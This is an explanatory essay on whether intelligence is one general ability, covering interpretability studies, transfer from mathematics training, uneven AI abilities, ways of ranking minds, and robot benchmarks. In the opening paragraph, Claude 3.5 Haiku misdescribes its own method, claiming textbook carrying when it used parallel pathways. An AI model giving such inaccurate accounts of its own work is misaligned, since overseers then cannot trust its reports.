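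Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate pathways to add numbers. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the textbook method of carrying the one.

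But a narrow procedure can be useful in many situations, as the fly's vector addition is. The part of the network that handles a 6 plus a 9 also became active when the model was working out the year a volume of a scientific journal appeared, although nobody had asked it to add anything.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that three medium-sized models use a tidier method. The models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by something like rotation. A model could use both rules of thumb and rotation to add. None of these studies found models using the column-by-column method taught in school.

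### Concepts that several languages share

The same Anthropic study contains some of the best evidence for general machinery. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and looked for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for a recognisable idea. In all three languages, the model used the same features for smallness, the idea of an opposite, and largeness. Features specific to each language then turned the result into the right word.

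To test whether the shared features caused the model's answers, the researchers suppressed the one for opposites and inserted one for synonyms, taken from an English question. The model then produced a word for "little" or "tiny" in whichever language it was using. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing one part had the predicted effect in three languages. Larger models also seem to share a larger proportion of their features between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku's proportion was more than twice that of a smaller model.

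This shows that a model can learn something in one language and use it in another, but not that one mechanism handles most kinds of problem, since an idea such as "opposite" is useful for only some questions.

Researchers can also disable parts of a model to see which abilities it loses, much as neurologists study the effects of strokes. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched 18 language models using a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the human brain. They looked for units that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Disabling these units severely impaired performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of random units did not. With the same method, they found specialised units for reasoning or for social understanding in some models but not in others, so models with similar abilities may organise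 them differently.

### Does training in mathematics improve anything else?

Training experiments come closest to distinguishing Epoch's two worlds. If one ability underlies performance in every subject, training a model on mathematics should improve its performance in unrelated subjects. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, often in mathematics because a computer can check the answers.

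In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone using two methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of task, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks such as following instructions.

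The training method therefore matters as well as the subject. The researchers found that imitation changed the model's internal representations much more than reinforcement did. So a lack of transfer can result from damage to existing skills, and does not necessarily mean that mathematics has nothing in common with other subjects.

Transfer also depends on what the model already knows. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and reading tables. Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other subjects. They improved much less at logic, simulation and reading tables unless they practised those directly. The first three subjects are common in the text models first learn from, and the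 other three are rarer.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, supports this. They rewarded a model's answers to mathematical problems at random, regardless of correctness, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The model already had a useful habit of writing computer code as it reasoned, and the training made this more common. Models from other families, which lacked the habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

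Training in mathematics may improve a model's performance in other subjects by teaching it to take more steps or to check its work. These habits are general in that they can help with many subjects, but learning them need not make the model better at thinking in general. They resemble the executive processes in process overlap theory, which contribute to many tasks without solving any of them alone.

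Transfer can also begin earlier, when a model is first trained on text. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on ordinary text with models trained on a mixture of text and computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent, and made the models about twelve times better at programming. Practice in one subject can therefore improve a model's performance in others, but it improves the practised subject far more.

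This pattern lies between Epoch's two worlds, and the trials of working-memory training in people showed even less transfer. But the AI experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Training may transfer further in larger models if they share more of their internal features, and results from a 14-billion-parameter model can't show whether it does.

### A general factor can coexist with very uneven abilities

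Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Karpathy contrasted these systems with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

AI agents also perform unevenly on research tasks inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete such tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, but it varied widely between types of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of the figures for broader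 categories.

| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These figures are compatible with a general factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance. Suppose that a second company's agents succeed 10 percentage points less often than OpenAI's at every type of work, and a third company's 20 points less often. The correlation between any two types of work would then be 1, and one factor would explain all the variance. Yet all three companies' agents would be good at monitoring and bad at writing this kind of code. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models on each test, so the result doesn't depend on whether the average score on that test is 79 per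 cent or 25.

The table doesn't prove that the agents' abilities are uneven either. Monitoring a training run may be easier than writing code for a complex system, for people as well as machines. The rates also depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. To show that AI abilities are uneven in a way that human abilities are not, you need tasks whose order of difficulty is different for people and models.

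AI models can do well on difficult tasks and still fail at simple ones. R&D World reports that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while the best model on a test of reading clock faces was right 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. In a February 2026 test, 42 of 53 models recommended walking rather than driving to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Newer models may have fixed these failures, but developers can fix individual failures without making a model's abilities more even overall.

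Haznitrama and colleagues found a difference of this kind within a single task. The player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. People did better when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored almost zero on the hard version with pictures. When the researchers also described the boxes in words, GPT-5's score in one version rose from 0.631 to 0.989, even though the words added no information about where the token might be. GPT-5 could evidently reason about the boxes, but had trouble doing so from a picture.

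In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should measure breadth directly instead of looking for intelligence behind the scores. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, which does not assume a hidden trait. They also consider which tasks a model fails. Suppose two models each solve half of the tasks, but one solves the easier half while the other fails some trivial tasks and solves some very hard ones. They count the first as more general because it is more predictable.

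This separates two things that an average score combines, but the formula is flawed. It rates a model as more general the more closely its successes cluster on the scale of difficulty. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 therefore counts as less general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 5, because its successes are more spread out, even though it can do everything the other can. The measure makes sense only for comparing models with the same total success. It also needs a scale of difficulty, and the clock example shows that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines.

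Most benchmarks also differ from much real work in that a computer can mark the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from inside two AI companies. At OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent was about nine minutes. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the programmers who set the times for the benchmark. Even divided by ten, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times too long. The AI general factor may therefore be a good guide to how models will rank on the next benchmark, but a much poorer guide to how well any of them will do work that a computer cannot mark.

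## Can animals, humans and AI systems be placed on one scale?

Researchers can rank AI models by benchmark score because the models all answer the same questions. To add crows and people to the same ranking, they would need either a fair way to combine very different abilities into one number or a reason to think that combining them is unnecessary.

### When one mind beats another at everything

We can rank two minds without a common scale if one is better at every ability. Suppose A scores higher than B on each of ten tests, so that A dominates B. A's weighted total will be higher whatever the weights are, as long as they are all positive. The tests don't need comparable units, because we only need to know who did better on each one.

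*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, accurate hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder far surpasses the post's author in all of them, so it makes sense to call them better at the position. Similarly, machines could become more intelligent than people by overtaking them in one ability after another, with no single moment at which it happened.

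If you pick two people at random and compare them on ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one dominates the other, meaning that they are better at all ten, is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If the abilities follow a bell curve and correlate with one another at 0.5, which is within the range for human test batteries, the chance rises to 2 in 11. A general factor therefore makes dominance much more common, but in most pairs neither person is better at all ten abilities.

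### When neither does

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines three minds scored out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, none of which beats another in all three areas. He measures each mind's power by multiplying its scores, because a mind that was very weak in one area would lose to a more balanced rival. Other ways of combining the scores rank the minds differently.

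| Rule | (10, 10, 10) | (20, 20, 5) | (100, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Take the lowest score | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Add the scores with weights of 1, 6 and 20 | 270 | 240 | 230 |

Multiplying ranks the most lopsided mind first. If all three minds took equal effort to build, as Armstrong supposes, a developer who wanted power should build the specialist. Ranking minds by their weakest ability instead moves the balanced mind from last to first and ties the other two. The weights in the bottom row completely reverse Armstrong's order.

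Each rule suits some purpose. Using the lowest score makes sense for a job in which any weakness is fatal, and a weighted sum makes sense when strengths can make up for weaknesses. But if the scores are multiplied, the ranking also depends on where each scale starts, and nobody knows what zero social intelligence would be. If every score were 4 points lower, the products would be 216, 256 and 96, and the specialist would fall from first to last.

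The same thing happens with real benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the model struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack, but did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths, so one of them might have come first if the set had included a couple more precision tasks.

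### The case against a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If it had only one, Kelly says, we should be able to rank animals such as an octopus, a horse, a dolphin and a parrot by intelligence, but nobody can. A squirrel can remember where it has put thousands of acorns, which people can't do. Kelly also thinks engineering trade-offs will stop any mind from being best at everything, just as no single machine, after 200 years of industry, outdoes an average person at every physical task.

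Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field also takes many skills, yet centre fielders can be better at it than the rest of us. Abilities trade off against each other when resources are fixed, but one mind may have far more memory and computing power than another and so be better at everything.

The squirrel example is a stronger objection because people don't outperform squirrels on every ability if remembering where acorns are buried counts as one. Yet hardly anyone doubts that people are more intelligent. In practice, we accept a ranking if it holds for most reasonable ways of weighting the abilities. Suppose a person is 50 points ahead of a squirrel on nine abilities and 50 points behind on acorn memory. The squirrel ranks higher only if acorn memory gets more than half of the total weight. A parrot and a dolphin have more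 evenly matched strengths, so a small change in the weights might reverse their order.

In the blog post *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He doesn't dispute g, which he compares to horsepower, a real quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. He objects to the idea of intelligence as a power to solve any problem. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is smart, for example, can depend on whether you want to win or lose, or on whether you're playing under professional or college rules. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

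Pinker is right that nobody can rate a strategy without choosing a goal, but it doesn't follow that the abilities behind different strategies are separate, because one ability can serve many goals. Someone who understands basketball well, for example, can win, lose on purpose, or adapt to a change of rules.

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam describe intelligence as a "hominin-shaped heuristic", a rough rule that our ancestors evolved for spotting useful people. (Hominins are humans and their extinct close relatives.) In their account, we call behaviour intelligent when it solves a problem in a way we didn't expect. California ground squirrels impress us when they chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves, which hides their scent. The same squirrels look stupid when they freeze in front of a car, although freezing is also an evolved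 defence against predators. Once we understand how an animal or a machine does something, it stops surprising us and we stop calling it intelligent.

This plausibly explains why people change their minds about what counts as intelligence, as they did about chess, but it doesn't show that intelligence exists only in the observer. An animal's ability to get round a new barrier doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised by it, even if people chose the barrier.

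A more damaging objection, from Desmond and Haslam, is that a few tests can stand in for many only if the abilities involved go together. A person who speaks fluently can almost certainly also plan a dinner, because those abilities develop together in people. But a sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count, so it is a mistake to infer one ability from the other, or to infer a language model's other abilities from its fluent writing. Tests that can stand in for many others in people may not do so in otters or machines.

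### A thousand Einsteins' worth of time

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admits he has no principled definition of general intelligence, but answers Pinker with a thought experiment. He imagines an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then adds equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all working together. Aaronson thinks almost anyone would call the result superintelligent.

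Pinker replies that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, citing his resistance to quantum mechanics and his belief that only a world government could save humanity. A faster Einstein would make the same mistakes sooner. Speed also helps little when a search grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to check, a searcher a thousand times faster can only handle theories about ten bits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Scientists also have to wait for experiments, which faster thinking can't speed up.

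Aaronson's answer to the point about search is convincing. The simulated Einstein has the real one's talent for finding short cuts through the possible theories, and also thinks faster. The point about experiments is harder to answer, because a year of running the simulation would provide a thousand years of thought but only one year of new data.

A sped-up Einstein could do anything the original could do by thinking, and do it sooner, so we can rank him above the original without a scale. This kind of dominance is enough to show that "smarter than a human" can have a clear meaning, but it doesn't help us rank minds with different strengths, such as a sped-up Einstein and a slowed-down von Neumann.

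### Generality without a sharp threshold

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that some AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they accept any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. A human has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at sums. Chen and colleagues think it fair to judge AI by its behaviour, as we judge other people. They say current language models provide stronger behavioural evidence of general intelligence than we usually ask of a person.

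They also deny that general intelligence requires a body. We would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence.

Philosophers replying on Daily Nous found weaknesses in both arguments. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then call it a human-centred bias to include tasks that involve movement. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers, so behaviour alone can't be enough to show intelligence. A glance is normally enough to tell you that fruit in a shop grew on a plant, but if you knew that people had been filling shops with convincing imitations, you would want to know where it came from.

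Chen and colleagues are right that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. "Tall" is useful even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. But height is a single quantity, and Kelly and Pinker doubt that intelligence is, so allowing a vague threshold doesn't answer their objection.

### Measuring how far and how evenly a mind succeeds

One response is to use two numbers instead of one. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate capability, which is how much an agent can do, from generality, which is how reliably it solves everything up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Then:

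capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Capability is the area under a graph of the agent's success rate against difficulty. M is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks. Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread, so a smaller spread means higher generality. Because 1/S can be infinite, generality is also rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In the following example, difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

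| Agent | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

An agent that solved every task up to difficulty 10 would also have a generality of 1, so this measure doesn't penalise it for being able to do more, whereas Dhar and colleagues' formula does. If two agents both have perfect generality, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves. It therefore dominates the other, and capability alone is enough to rank them.

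With real data, measures of capability and generality often give different results. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet had very high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed this pattern but failed on easy ones that followed another, a weakness that a single scale would have hidden.

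The analysis includes an earlier experiment in which ten rats had to pick out a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 to remember. The rats' generality averaged only 0.28, so the number of smells was a poor guide to whether a rat would succeed. A rat whose memory held a fixed number of smells should have succeeded up to that number and then failed. In another experiment, 1,472 people, five macaques and six types of neural network had to identify objects in distorted pictures. People had the highest capability and generality. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques always scored above 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50, but none of the networks did. Those networks are much older than today's models, so the result is weak evidence about current AI.

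Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. One exception was a simple test of learning from rewards, in which machines were about as capable as people and more general.

The measure also depends heavily on how researchers define difficulty. In a comparison of 419 programs that identify species of iris from flower measurements, a flower counted as hard if the most similar flowers belonged to other species, and a neural network had the highest capability. With the same programs and flowers, a much simpler method came first when difficulty was defined as the number of questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower.

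A bigger obstacle to a common scale is that capability is measured in the same units as difficulty. The unit is the number of smells for the rats, and a measure of how much computing it takes to find the pattern for the letter series. A rat's capability of 30 therefore can't be compared directly with a program's capability of 12. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that researchers will find a universal measure of difficulty, but the 2021 results don't rely on one.

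### Tests for machines and tasks from animal research

In 2025 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. They rated the questions in 63 tasks, tested 15 language models, and used the resulting profiles to predict which new questions a model would get right. The scales put questions from very different benchmarks in the same units. But each model gets 18 scores, so ranking two models overall still requires weighting the scales unless one model is ahead on all 18. The study could not test animals because its questions are written.

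The Animal-AI project gives artificial agents the kinds of task that researchers give to animals. An agent moves around a simulated arena looking for green balls, which stand for food. It may have to go round a transparent barrier, or search for a ball that has rolled out of sight. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 agents from the project's first competition, held in 2019, with 52 children aged six to ten, who played the tasks as a computer game. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better at detours and at finding hidden objects. Children also did better than the leading language models of 2024 when Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested those models in the arena.

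These comparisons involve children and machines but no animals. A crow's score on a test with a real transparent barrier isn't directly comparable with an agent's score on a simulated version, because the crow has to deal with reflections, hunger and a body. The arena therefore gives AI and people a common test, but its only link to animals is the design of its tasks.

### Is any robot as smart as a cat?

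LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, yet in July 2026 he said that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. "Nearly as smart" suggests a single scale on which robots are far below cats. The remark makes more sense as a claim about particular abilities, which can be tested.

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published results for nine language models that each controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes the robot as having 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and were then tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It got full marks for crossing a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and mastered tasks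 with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If it succeeded in all ten episodes of each of these four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models put a total of five dishes in the rack.

A cat would fail almost all of these tasks because it has no hands and doesn't follow instructions. Those failures would not measure the cat's intelligence, just as failing to catch a mouse would not measure a robot's. The test also leaves out much of what cats do well. A separate controller kept the humanoid balanced, whereas a cat has to balance itself while it jumps and turns. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the winning model, had to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which would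 give a mouse time to escape.

The scores also depend on things other than the model. Macphail raised the same difficulty about comparing species. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong also describes, robot arms controlled by Astra had to stand three bottles upright. They succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with their original control software and in all 10 after the researchers improved the software but kept the same model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how language models controlled a robot, from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions.

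Other tests show how quickly small errors add up. The Robots' Last Exam sets whole jobs, such as making a drink in a café. Nine models controlling a simulated robot completed none of its 16 jobs, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*. With free-floating grippers in place of a body, the best model completed five. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* describes a test in which the best models succeeded in about a third of tasks with eight to ten actions in a row. If errors on each action were independent, the models would have got each action right about 89 per cent of the time. Models built to control robots did worse, and one of the leading ones almost never completed five actions.

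Skill at one kind of movement is also a poor predictor of skill at others. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has. But Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes a robotics founder who says picking up a Coke can is still very difficult.

LeCun is therefore probably right about fast, agile movement in unfamiliar places, where robots are still far behind cats. But his claim fails as an overall ranking, because a robot controlled by a leading language model can follow spoken instructions and use an abacus, which no cat can do. Neither is better at everything, so which one ranks higher depends on how much weight we give each ability.

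A fairer comparison would use problems that a cat and an AI system can both attempt, such as getting round a barrier, finding food that has moved out of sight, or learning which of two doors opens. Researchers could count how many attempts each one needs, which would fit LeCun's own view that speed of learning is what should be measured. The Animal-AI arena already has simulated versions of some of these tasks, and a cat could do physical versions.
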